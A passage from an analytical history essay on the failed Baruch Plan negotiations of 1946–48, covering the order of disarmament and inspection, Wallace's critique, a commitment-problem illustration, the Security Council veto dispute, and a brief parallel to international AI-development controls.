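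John Hancock, Baruch's associate, saw the difficulty with Ridgway's position. He said the United States could not decide the date alone, so the treaty would have to state exactly which conditions came first and who would judge whether the parties had met them. General Kenney suggested that the judge be the Military Staff Committee, a United Nations body representing the military chiefs of the five permanent members. That would have "the merit of retaining the veto", because the committee reported to the Security Council. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's advisers, thought this a very good idea, at least for some conditions.

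Kenney's arrangement would have let the United States keep its bombs for as long as it liked by refusing to certify that the time had come to give them up. The Soviet Union would have had the same veto but no use for it, since it was very unlikely to block American disarmament. The delegation discussed this while asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment.

### The ban first

Gromyko's draft convention required the United States to give up its bombs before the two sides agreed on controls. According to Atomic Archive, the Soviets argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to press other countries into accepting its plan. In their view, removing the bombs would end that pressure and let the two sides discuss controls as equals.

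Putting the ban before controls also served Soviet interests. The United States would have to give up its whole stockpile, while the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, would only have to promise not to build any. The draft convention provided no inspectors to check whether it kept that promise. Wu notes that the Soviet side acknowledged that an agreement on control might never follow the ban.

American officials answered that disarming first would leave them with no protection against a secret programme. If the United States destroyed its bombs in three months and the committees then spent two years arguing about controls, a country that had secretly kept building could become the only atomic power, and no one would have had the right to inspect it in the meantime. Speaking at Freedom House in October 1946, Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament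 in the cause of good will". Truman had been blunter in a letter to him in July, writing that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against them.

This was a sound objection to the order of steps the Soviets proposed, although the American sacrifice would have been smaller than Truman's image suggests. Gromyko's draft left every nation in charge of its own plants. The United States would have scrapped its bombs but kept the factories, the engineers and the fuel, and it could have built new bombs well before the Soviet Union built its first. The real danger for the Americans was that they would honour the ban and stop watching for cheats.

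In the second year of the talks, the delegates disagreed over whether the Commission's report should call for the "destruction" or the "disposal" of existing bombs. The Soviet Union wanted "destruction". The report already said "disposal", which meant taking apart the mechanism and using the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. The American representative said the fuel was the real issue, because anyone who had it could soon have a bomb again. The Soviet representative agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel, but he would not discuss control of it separately from destroying the weapons. The delegates tried to write a resolution but could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

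At the General Assembly in Paris in the autumn of 1948, the Soviet delegation, led by Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Vyshinsky, changed its position and proposed two conventions, one banning atomic weapons and the other setting up international control. Governments would sign both and bring them into force at the same time. On paper, this met the oldest American complaint, that the ban would come first.

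The Western majority rejected the offer for two reasons. First, that spring it had already turned down the same controls, which dated from June 1947. Second, even if both treaties took effect on the same day, the ban would apply immediately, while the inspectorate would take years to recruit, train and equip. During those years the United States would have had no bombs and no reliable way of knowing whether anyone else was making them, much as under the sequence Gromyko originally proposed.

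A fairly obvious answer to the second objection was to tie each reduction in the stockpile to a working part of the control system, for example a set number of bombs for a set number of mines under inspection. The majority did not propose this in 1948. Its formula, hardly changed since 1946, was that the United States would give up its weapons when the safeguards in operation "provided security for all participating states". The Commission's third report repeated the first report's passage on stages word for word and added that further detail would be useless until the two sides agreed on principles. Moscow was asking for a date, the one detail that might have shown whether agreement was possible.

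### Wallace and the two cards

The sharpest attack on the order of steps in the American plan came from inside Truman's cabinet. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, sent Truman a letter on 23 July 1946. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked how American actions since the war looked to other countries. He listed continued bomb production, the atomic tests at Bikini that month, new long-range bombers, and air bases from which the United States could bomb half the globe. He asked how Americans would feel if the Soviet Union had the bomb and they did not.

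An editors' note to *Eleanor Roosevelt to William Schafer* (1946) quotes Wallace's best-known passage. He wrote that the United States was asking the Soviet Union "to reveal her only two cards immediately", after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". The cards were how far Soviet scientists had got and how much uranium and thorium the country had. Both had bargaining value only while the Americans did not know them, and the American plan required the Soviet Union to reveal at least the second at the start.

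Wallace wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", in which the United States would disclose information and destroy its bombs at a specified time. According to *Wallace Again*, a press report from that September in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, he conceded that the Soviet government might prefer to stall until it had caught up. He still thought the United States should seek an agreement.

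The letter became public on 18 September, when a leak seemed likely, and Truman, already embarrassed by Wallace's speech on Russia, asked him to resign. A note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* records that Wallace and a furious Baruch met at the end of the month without agreeing, and that Baruch then told a press conference that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire*, Baruch also claimed that Wallace had admitted his errors in private and then refused to sign a statement saying so. Wallace did not accept that he had any facts wrong.

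Baruch had the better case on the text of the proposals. He had told the Commission in June that the treaty would lay out the stages, and Hancock said much the same in a closed meeting in August. An American president therefore could not have learned what the Soviets had and then abandoned the plan without breaking the treaty.

But Wallace's account of the offer before the Soviet Union in July 1946 was close to the truth. The United States had proposed no timetable, and its own officers did not think it had promised to destroy anything. The Commission's first report later let the Commission itself decide, by majority vote, when each stage was complete. This made the judgement formally international, but the Soviet Union had lost every important vote in the Commission, so it may have seen little difference between the Commission's discretion and American discretion.

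Wallace's remedy of a specified date also had a weakness. It protected the Soviet Union from American delay, but it didn't protect the United States if the date arrived before the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors. A treaty could have covered both cases by listing conditions, setting a deadline for meeting them, and specifying what each side could take back if the other missed it. Hancock's remarks in August partly suggested this approach, but nobody put such a schedule before the Commission.

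### The commitment problem

Wallace and Baruch were both describing what political scientists now call a commitment problem. Two parties would each gain from completing a deal, but one must give something up first. Once it does, the other is in a stronger position and may no longer want to do its part. The second party can promise beforehand, even sincerely, that it will follow through, but no court can enforce the promise. The party that has to go first foresees this and refuses the deal.

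This commitment problem is separate from secret cheating. Better inspection helps when a government fears that its rival is breaking the agreement unobserved, but here the rival can break it openly. If the United States had received the ore survey and then announced that the world situation no longer allowed it to give up its bombs, everyone would have known, but the Soviet Union would already have revealed its ore deposits.

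Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. They are an illustration and do not estimate anything about 1946. A state gains 10 if the deal is completed, and loses 20 if it discloses what it has and the other side stops. Write p for the probability, in its own judgement, that the deal will be completed. Joining is worthwhile only if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 0

which works out as p > 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will refuse, although it thinks success more likely than failure and would be glad of it.

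Now divide the deal into ten steps, so that the first disclosure risks a loss of only 2. Suppose also that a partner who honours the first step will honour all the others. The condition becomes

10p − 2(1 − p) > 0

and the threshold falls to 1/6. The prize and the partner are the same as before, but a government that expects to be let down four times in five should now join, because it will find out cheaply.

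This is the arithmetic behind Acheson's remark about playing pool, and it explains why stages appealed both to people who distrusted the Soviet Union and to people who hoped for the best. The result depends heavily on what is assumed about the partner. A government planning to cheat at the end has good reason to behave well while the stakes are low. Suppose instead that each of the ten steps carries an independent risk of failure, and that a state loses 2 for every step it has taken when the other side stops. The state should then start only if each step is at least about 93 per cent safe, which gives roughly an even chance of finishing. That threshold is lower than two in three but far higher than one in six.

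The steps also have to be small. If the first step alone means losing 15 of the 20, the threshold is 15/25, or 60 per cent, so dividing the deal achieves almost nothing.

### Why the bargain would not divide

The American sequence required a large first step from the Soviet Union. A survey of its uranium and thorium would have given away most of what it had to bargain with, along with the military geography that made its government fear inspection. The step was also irreversible. If an agreement breaks down, a state can limit its losses by stopping payments, or reopen a plant it has closed, but it cannot take back a map of its ore deposits.

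American officials were themselves reluctant to share information about ore. Early in 1946, a memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed exchanging information about raw materials for the time being. Yet the plan Baruch presented a few months later made raw materials the first item of business for every country.

The survey could perhaps have gone region by region, with an American concession after each. The consultants gave a good technical reason for doing the survey early, because an Authority that ran the known mines while unknown ones operated elsewhere would give false comfort. But the order that made technical sense was not the fair one, and nobody had asked the consultants, who were technical men, to design a fair sequence. They left that to the negotiators, who did not design one either.

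The Americans would also have to disclose things they could not take back. They would have to share part of the secret with other governments merely to discuss the plan, and the Authority would later need the practical knowledge to run the plants. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that, within a period of years, the plan would eliminate nearly all the factors that gave the United States its preferred position. If the arrangement broke down after that, the United States could seize back the plants on its territory, but Soviet engineers would keep what they had learned at the Authority.

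Knowledge also weakened the last step, American disarmament, which was supposed to compensate the Soviet Union for all the earlier ones. After dismantling its bombs, the United States would still have had hundreds of people who had designed, built and tested atomic weapons, while the treaty would have forbidden the Soviet Union to acquire the same experience. Baruch's plan reserved research on explosives to the Authority, which would have narrowed this gap over time if Soviet scientists had joined its staff in any number. For some years, though, if the agreement had collapsed, the United States would have begun the resulting arms race with a head start. Because the United States could partly reverse its concession and the Soviet Union mostly could not, even the completed deal was worth less to Moscow than the Americans supposed.

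At the August meeting several officers and advisers tried to divide the last step into smaller ones. Eberstadt suggested that the United States might first hold the bombs as a trustee and then pass them to a United Nations force, with the bombs destroyed only at the end. General Cabell raised the possibility of distributing bomb components among several powers, so that no single nation could use them. The others objected that any great power could veto assembling the bombs, and that the bombs would not deter anyone if they could not be used immediately.

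The Americans did not agree on whether the world should end up with no bombs. General Lemnitzer worried that if the international body had none, a nation would have a stronger incentive to get some and use them. A member of the delegation's staff answered that a world without bombs would give a longer warning, since a violator would have to start from the beginning. Hancock admitted that the delegation's thinking "had not completely jelled". It was hard for Gromyko to accept a schedule when the Americans had not decided where it would end.

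The delegation did not raise these ideas outside the meeting. Hancock said there that it did not intend to compromise on its basic principles. Groves said the Soviet Union must be seen to have had every chance to accept, so that if it refused, the United States would have the world's support for whatever it did next. A government that expects refusal has little reason to work out which concessions it could make earlier.

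### How long the monopoly would last

How much the United States should concede for an agreement depended on how soon it would lose its atomic monopoly anyway. If the Soviet Union was three years from a bomb, an early concession might secure terms that would soon be unobtainable, but if it was twenty years away, the United States would lose almost nothing by waiting.

When Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, proposed approaching the Soviet Union about the bomb in the autumn of 1945, Truman's cabinet disagreed over whether other countries could build one. Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, wrote in a letter that he doubted the Soviet Union could, and he credited the United States with a unique genius for technology (*Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). Wallace argued in his letter that no substantial scientific secret was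 keeping other nations from making atomic bombs (*Pages 76-78 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). By July 1946 he expected several countries to have them within five or ten years.

Groves's opinion carried more weight than Bush's or Conant's because he had run the project. He thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, because he had a low opinion of Soviet industry and believed the country lacked good uranium ore, which the United States and Britain had been buying up elsewhere. Ore turned out to be available in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. Bush and Conant, who had expected the monopoly to last three or four years, had looked mainly at the science, which was not secret.

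The long estimates were only part of the reason for American policy. Bush expected a short monopoly and still argued for stages because of the Soviet armies in Europe. But the belief that there was time removed the best reason to hurry. In May 1946, Time reported that officials saw the bomb as one of the few remaining restraints on Soviet power politics and intended to wait and see.

The monopoly was also weaker than all but a few people knew. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. It kept them in parts, and a trained crew needed about two days to assemble one. American planners meant to use the bombs to stop the Red Army from occupying western Europe, but 13 bombs could not have done so, though they could have done terrible damage.

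The small size of the American stockpile probably made the concession harder, even though there was so little to give up. The bomb's diplomatic value came from what other governments imagined the United States had, and an early stage in which both sides declared their holdings would have ended that. Although Wallace did not mention it, the Americans therefore had a hidden card of their own, which would lose value once shown. The military responded to the shortage of bombs by making more. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's history of the American atomic programme, covers new production plants in 1948 and a series of weapon tests in the Pacific that spring, during the weeks before the Commission in New York sent off its last report.

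By then both governments were acting as though there would be no treaty. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the Baruch Plan a dead letter by early 1947, with the Soviet Union continuing its crash programme and the United States enlarging its arsenal. If every country had signed the American plan on the day of Groves's five-year estimate, the United States would have given up its last bomb in August 1951 at the earliest. The Soviet Union refused and was able to test its own bomb two years before that, on 29 August 1949.

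A CIA memorandum of 20 September 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, but the analysts had not yet heard about it.

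## The dispute over the veto

Even with agreement on inspectors and a timetable, a treaty would still have needed a way to deal with violations. Baruch wanted violators punished immediately, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would not give up the veto, and by the end of 1946 reporters treated this as the main point still in dispute. Several of the Americans who knew the plan best thought the issue did not matter.

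### The rule Baruch wanted to change

The Security Council had eleven members in 1946. Every decision needed seven votes, and any of the five permanent members could block a decision on matters other than procedure by voting against it. The Charter required members involved in a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or the use of force. The Soviet Union or the United States could therefore veto such action against itself.

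The American government had itself wanted the veto. According to Ruth Russell's study of American policy, which Wu quotes, American experts looked for a formula that would let the Council override a single great power. They gave up because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into an unknown future war without its consent. Officials also doubted that Congress would ever give so much authority to an untried organisation. A year after the Charter, Baruch asked for an exception to the veto. According to Atomic Archive, he thought a simple majority should decide penalties for atomic violations.

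### How punishment got into the plan

Lilienthal's consultants had deliberately left punishment out of their proposal. Conant warned them at the start that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one consultant thought it would be presumptuous for technical men to pronounce on them. The group still discussed what would follow a violation. One consultant imagined the ruler of a fictional country sending soldiers to seize a plant from the Authority. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb. In that time, the other member countries, getting no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, would go to war with conventional weapons, starting with an attack on the plant. The consultants therefore expected a violation to lead to war, and they left politicians to work out who would declare it.

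Baruch initially told Byrnes that the talks might be used to disarm the world of all weapons, since no plan for atomic energy alone gave any guarantee. Byrnes called this a serious mistake, and a senator told Baruch to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch, limited to atomic energy, then looked for the most secure system he could get. He also shared a growing belief in Washington that any violator would probably be the Soviet Union or one of its allies. The Soviet Union had used its veto often in the Council's first months and seemed likely to use it again to protect itself.

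When the Acheson and Lilienthal groups met Baruch's team, they unanimously opposed penalties as unworkable in the political conditions of the time. Baruch's people replied that the existing plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security. Baruch also thought the warning period would be shorter than the consultants' estimate of a year, perhaps as little as three months, and that new technology could shorten it further. It is unclear where he got the three-month figure, but it explains why he told the Commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate".

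The military gave Baruch mixed advice. Eisenhower and Nimitz doubted that sanctions would work or that other governments would accept them, while General Carl Spaatz of the air forces liked the idea. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wrote that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make countries comply. In his letter, which is in the State Department papers, he recommended "automatic and certain punishment" by majority vote of the Security Council and predicted that it would be difficult to get the veto repealed for this purpose.

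Leahy's main proposal was to outlaw the use of atomic bombs in war except in retaliation for another country's unlawful use. A violation of that rule would be obvious, and the victims would already be at war. Baruch wanted governments to punish a country for seizing an atomic plant or running one without a licence, perhaps months before it had a bomb. Acting that early would prevent much more harm, but it would also require governments to start a war over a plant.

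Truman approved the penalties and the exception to the veto, and on 12 June Baruch described the plan to a Senate committee, whose members seemed pleased with it. On 20 June, after Gromyko had spoken, a reporter at Truman's press conference began a rather muddled question about the veto. Truman said he endorsed the plan "including all the provisions which are in it" (transcript, Truman Library, 1946).

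### Three different vetoes

People used "veto" to mean at least three powers a government might have: to block the creation of a control system, to block a particular inspection or licence once the system was running, or to block punishment after a violation. Baruch's speech was about punishment, but Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Energy*, a press report from New York that day, described him as demanding that there be no veto in the Authority itself. The American plan did exclude a veto there too, since the Authority would make its own administrative decisions, but that demand was much less controversial.

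Governments would always have the power to refuse the system altogether, because none had to sign the treaty. The Soviet position on the other two powers took longer to emerge and changed during the autumn.

In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Foreign Minister Molotov and to Beria that their side appeared to oppose verification altogether. The historian David Holloway recounts the episode in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's files. On 29 October Molotov proposed general disarmament and an atomic ban to the General Assembly, and the Americans attacked him for leaving out international control. He asked Stalin for permission to add it, with special inspection bodies "in the Security Council system", and Stalin agreed on 9 November.

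The phrase about the Security Council worried the other delegations because it suggested that a great power might veto an inspector's visit. Molotov's deputy, Vyshinsky, added to their worry by insisting on a veto over the inspectors' day-to-day activities, according to Time's *Veto? What Veto?*.

On 4 December Molotov reversed this. According to the summary in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, he said the Council's permanent members would have to be unanimous to decide on disarmament, ban atomic weapons and create the control commissions. After that, the rule of unanimity "had nothing to do with the work of the control commissions". A permanent member could not use its veto to stop the system operating, and any attempt to prevent an inspection would violate the Council's decision. A report in Papers Past records that Senator Tom Connally welcomed this for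 the United States. In the same debate, Sir Hartley Shawcross set out Britain's policy that any inspection system must operate free of the veto, which Molotov had now accepted.

Molotov had explained his reasoning to Stalin three days earlier. In *Cable Nos. 512-515, Molotov to Druzhkov (Stalin)* (1946), he wrote that the convention would not need to mention a veto, because it should contain only articles that the Soviet Union had already agreed to apply without one. A government that can reject any clause before signing has less need to block action afterwards. The Americans made nearly the same argument about sanctions. They said that an exception to the veto would not damage the principle of unanimity, because states would enter the treaty freely and the exception would cover only atomic energy. Gromyko rejected this reasoning for sanctions, although Molotov accepted it for inspections.

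| | Creating the system | Daily inspections | Punishing a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Any state may refuse the treaty | No veto | No veto |
| **Soviet Union, December 1946** | Great powers must be unanimous | No veto, under rules set by the Security Council | Veto stays |
| **Still in dispute** | Little | Who writes the inspectors' rules | The whole question |

Molotov's concession left the Security Council to write the inspectors' rules, so a permanent member could still veto a rule it disliked, such as one that let inspectors arrive unannounced. Four days after Molotov's statement, Vyshinsky kept returning to its wording about rules drawn up by the Council. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations cabled home that he appeared to have instructions to concede nothing. The Soviet government may have made the offer because it expected never to have to honour it.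 Holloway warns that the cables do not show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

Still, the concession was on the record, and Gromyko stood by a version of it on 30 December. But he would not give up the veto over punishment. If a great power refused to admit inspectors, the matter would go to the Security Council, where that power could veto any response.

### Nine votes to two

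The Soviet Union had good reason to keep the veto, because it would lose any vote without one. Of the eleven governments on the Security Council in 1946, it could rely only on itself and Poland. The other nine all voted for Baruch's report on 30 December, and seven votes were enough for the Council to act. Baruch's exception applied equally to every permanent member, but of the two powers, only the United States could expect to assemble seven votes against the other. The historian Nic Lewis, quoted in Summerscales (2026), *The Race to Nonproliferation*, says that the Soviets thought the Americans had an unfair advantage in the Council, and the December vote suggests they had judged the numbers correctly.

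The list of punishable offences made this more serious because, as Wu observes, it covered virtually every possible breach. An official who turned away an inspector at a uranium mine might be hiding a bomb factory or protecting a secret unrelated to atomic energy. Under Baruch's rule, a majority of other governments would decide which it was and whether to treat the refusal as a threat to peace.

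Gromyko said in July 1946 that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. He had reason to think that challenges to the veto would extend beyond atomic energy. That autumn other governments proposed several resolutions on voting in the Security Council. The Department of State's *Editorial Note* records that by 1 December an Assembly committee had six to reconcile, including one from the Soviet Union. The committee failed to reconcile them. Britain supported Baruch on removing the veto over punishment for atomic violations, but would not support changing the Charter's general voting rule. Its delegate, Philip Noel-Baker, said in another debate, summarised in the National Library of New Zealand papers, that he would not ride roughshod over the strong convictions of an ally, the Soviet Union.

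Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu relies on, agreed with Baruch that the exception would leave the Charter legally intact. But he thought it looked to Moscow like a deliberate American attack on the basis of the postwar settlement, the principle that the great powers would act only together.

The obvious American objection, which is fairly strong, is that a treaty deters violations poorly if the accused state can veto its own punishment. The veto would also have let great powers protect their allies. The Soviet Union could have shielded Poland if it broke the treaty, for example, and France could have shielded Belgium. The Soviet argument explains why Moscow could not safely accept punishment by majority vote, but not how other states could have relied on a treaty that lacked it.

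### Would the vote have mattered?

Acheson thought the argument ignored what punishment would require. An embargo or a few divisions might be enough to punish a small country, but punishing the Soviet Union meant a world war, which governments would not start just because a committee had voted for it. In his memoirs, *Present at the Creation*, he wrote that only the United States could conceivably administer such a punishment. Moscow was therefore bound to see the clause as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance behind an American threat.

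Wallace said much the same in the July letter in which he attacked the order of concessions. He considered the veto irrelevant, because if one country broke the treaty the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. The columnist Walter Lippmann also thought Baruch was fighting over the wrong thing. Lippmann distrusted collective punishment because it meant making war on a whole nation in response to a crime, and he wanted international law to apply to the individuals responsible. Baruch's speech had borrowed this idea in passing, suggesting that the United Nations could prescribe individual punishment on the principles of Nuremberg. But the Nuremberg court could try German leaders because Allied armies had already occupied Germany.

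To test the criticism, suppose the treaty is in force, the Soviet Union seizes a plant, and the veto still applies. If the American government is willing to fight, the veto does not stop it. The Charter allows self-defence without a vote, and the American delegation had suggested in a memorandum to the Commission that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic one. The report of 30 December moved partway toward this. According to Kihss, the Authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members as well as to the United Nations, and a grave one might give rise to the right of self-defence. So a Soviet veto could not have hidden the violation or made it unlawful for others to respond. If the American government is unwilling to fight, removing the veto only lets a majority pass a resolution that nobody carries out.

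The critics were therefore right about the case that worried everyone most, a Soviet violation. Baruch's exception to the veto could not have made punishment of the Soviet Union swift or sure, least of all with the few bombs and soldiers the United States had in 1947. The critics were less right about minor violators with powerful allies. The exception might have brought other countries in against them, because an undecided government may join a war or an embargo if the Security Council has voted for it. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council and could not veto its call for help. Truman ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the Council recommended military assistance, but the vote helped him bring in troops from fifteen other countries.

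Time put the point more bluntly that December in *Atomic Age*, writing that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably be immoral enough to refuse its punishment.

Baruch replied that if the plan only gave warning, honesty required telling the American people how little that amounted to. He argued that a treaty that banned the bomb without providing for enforcement would let the public believe it was safe until it was too late to prepare. Baruch had lived through the signing of the pacts of the 1920s, and his phrase for a peace without penalties, "a feverish interlude between wars", fairly described what followed them.

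This is a serious argument, and the consultants had no complete answer to it. But it also counts against Baruch's own plan. A government that knew it had only a warning device would keep its army ready. Baruch's treaty promised certain punishment, but that punishment depended on whether particular governments would later choose to go to war, so a public that believed the promise would have been at least as badly deceived.

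### How Baruch ran out of room

Baruch had told the world that a treaty without sure punishment was a fraud, so he could hardly sign one. An American negotiator who had asked quietly for the exception to the veto might have traded it for something, such as firm rules on inspection. But Baruch had made the exception central to the plan in his opening speech, and within a week the president had publicly endorsed every provision.

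Franklin Lindsay's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946) records that he and Hancock, both on Baruch's staff, discussed the Commission's coming report with Acheson on 8 November. They suggested a single report that all twelve members could accept. It would list the points of complete agreement, then the principles that the United States and its friends supported, and then the Soviet and Polish position. That way, the Russians would not have to publicly oppose the American proposals, which might make it easier for them to change their minds later.

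Molotov's statement of 4 December would have provided material for the first part of such a report. On 5 December Baruch instead introduced his own principles, including the ban on vetoing punishment, and pressed for a vote. Time reported that he gave Gromyko three days to agree. By then Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had let it be known that they disliked American inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate showdown. Baruch gave way for the first time in six months, accepting a Canadian amendment that sent the report back to a working committee, which was to bring it into line with an Assembly resolution on disarmament that mentioned neither punishment nor vetoes. But he kept the substance, and the final text still banned any veto to protect a wilful violator.

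Wu, following Bechhoefer, says that Baruch missed another chance in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control body should decide "in appropriate cases" by majority vote. Asking which cases were appropriate would have moved the talks from the veto to the inspectors' powers, a much less sensitive subject. This criticism does not apply to Baruch in 1947, because he left his post on 4 January that year, according to a note to Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. However, Gromyko had used almost the same words on 30 December 1946, with Baruch in the room, and Baruch did not pursue the point.

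Asking probably would not have produced a treaty, because ownership and the order of disarmament were still unsettled. But Baruch's insistence let the Soviet Union reject the plan, in Bechhoefer's phrase, "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the Charter, which the United States had helped to write, and spend less time explaining why his government would not admit the Authority's staff.

A proposal for controlling AI can repeat Baruch's mistake even if it doesn't involve the Security Council. It might let a majority, a court or a panel of experts decide whether a country has trained a forbidden system, with no government able to block the finding. Its drafters would still have to explain who would shut down a great power's data centres against its will, and why the enforcing government would risk war to do so.

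## Why the negotiation failed, and what later agreements did differently

By the end of 1948 the Soviet Union had made concessions on all three disputes. Molotov had given up the veto over daily inspections, Gromyko had offered inspectors, and Vyshinsky had agreed that the ban and the controls could take effect on the same day. Yet the two sides were further from a treaty than in 1946, partly because the concessions were incomplete. But both governments may also have opposed a treaty for reasons largely unrelated to its clauses, and may have argued about the clauses because the Commission existed to discuss them.

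Historians have blamed Stalin's determination to have a bomb, Washington's reluctance to give up its own, and the wider quarrel over the postwar world.

### Stalin's bomb

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the talks in New York did not slow it. Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, a history of the Soviet project, argues in a Wilson Center article that Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. It therefore made sense for Moscow to criticise the Baruch Plan and propose a reasonable alternative, whether or not anyone there expected to sign it.

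Soviet officials sometimes came close to admitting this. On 29 October 1946, in a speech proposing general disarmament, Molotov warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". That month the diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Lindsay, Baruch's aide, that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, which recounts the conversation, adds that Lindsay left convinced that even a halt in American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection.

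Forty years later, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. In his view, Stalin also understood that Truman meant to keep the American ones, which makes the Soviet refusal partly a response to American policy.

Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) draws on Soviet archives. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing it, report that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructiveness or an arms race, and that he thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. This weakens any theory that better drafting would have helped, since the main thing the Americans could offer him was relief from the fear of an arms race. A 2009 review of the book in *Times Higher Education* concludes that Moscow would have rejected any scheme for surrendering weapons to an international authority, whatever tactics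 Washington used.

The evidence for this explanation is strong, but it consists mostly of what Stalin did and what other people later said about him. The cables Holloway discusses show Stalin approving drafts and correcting their wording, but they do not show him considering a treaty and choosing the bomb instead.

### Terms that Washington expected Moscow to refuse

The case against the Americans comes largely from two historians, Barton Bernstein in *The Quest for Security* and Gregg Herken in *The Winning Weapon*. Herken's title is a phrase from a period when some officials believed that the atomic monopoly, however short, would let the United States get its way in diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely heavily on Herken, describe Baruch and his team as committed only to a deal that required no substantial American compromise. When the Soviet Union rejected that deal, Baruch's team lost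 interest in international control altogether. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's view that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", because it had the bomb and the others didn't.

Craig and Radchenko make the more serious charge that Truman appointed Baruch to sink the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals. In early 1946 the columnist Drew Pearson revealed that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had penetrated the bomb project. They suggest that J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, leaked the story because he opposed sharing atomic secrets. In their view, Truman chose Baruch because any plan that involved trusting Moscow had become politically dangerous after the leak.

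In a review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Carew (2009), a retired Defense Department official, complains that the book speculates too much. Nobody has established exactly how Baruch was chosen, and Acheson and Groves say almost nothing about it in their memoirs. Truman's biographer Robert Donovan explained the choice by saying that Baruch's name would reassure the public and senior Republican senators. That seems likelier than Truman choosing Baruch to prevent a treaty. The Senate would have to approve any treaty, so a president who wanted one had just as much reason to appoint him.

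The milder charge is better supported. An offer can be sincere even if the people making it expect a refusal, and in August 1946 Groves was already planning the US response to one. Baruch would probably have signed his own plan if Gromyko had accepted it, but he would have accepted few other terms. Bernstein judged that neither power would take the risks the other required.

### The wider quarrel

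Larry Gerber's *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982) sets the negotiation within the larger conflict between the American and Soviet governments. By the time Baruch presented the plan, they had quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Truman had also cut off lend-lease, the wartime programme of American supplies, which Zaidi and Dafoe think may have hardened Soviet attitudes. The two governments could not agree on how to run Berlin, and an international authority would have required them to run mines and reactors together inside each other's borders.

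Britain's experience helps to test how much this conflict explains. Britain had helped to build the bomb, and Roosevelt had promised in writing that cooperation would continue. The United States ended it anyway, and in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing atomic secrets with any country. American reluctance therefore did not depend entirely on distrust of Stalin. An essay in The New York Review of Books, written as talks on strategic arms were reopening in Vienna, goes further and treats the episode as proof that no American government could have given up the secret unconditionally, even to a capitalist ally. The episode doesn't prove that, because Britain was asking for help in building bombs, not for a treaty against them.

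The other test came in 1955, after Stalin had died and both countries had hydrogen bombs. On 10 May the Soviet delegation in London suddenly accepted most of the West's disarmament proposals, a move the French delegate said looked too good to be true. The Soviet draft treaty included the limits on army size that the West had proposed, a staged end to nuclear weapons, and resident inspectors with "unimpeded access at all times to all objects of control". It also proposed control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to warn of surprise attack.

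The US government then began to back away from its own proposals. In July, speaking to reporters, Eisenhower wondered whether Americans were ready "to open up every one of our factories". Soon after the talks resumed at the end of August, the American delegate announced a reservation on all of his government's earlier proposals. The New York Review of Books essay attributes this mainly to Germany. West Germany had joined NATO, the Western alliance, five days before the Soviet offer, and its planned army would not have fitted under the ceilings.

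The essay is a polemic and only briefly covers problems with the Soviet draft, which left "objects of control" undefined and the Security Council veto in place. By 1955 there was also no reliable way to find bombs that either side had already hidden. Even so, the Soviet Union had conceded much of what the United States had demanded on inspection since 1946, and the two sides came no closer to agreement. The Americans had their own secrets to protect and wanted a German army.

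### More causes than the failure needed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have led to a treaty. Only distant counterfactuals might have done so, by which they mean worlds that differ from the real one in large ways. They list these:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world. One historian, Vladislav Zubok, has speculated that this might have followed if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.
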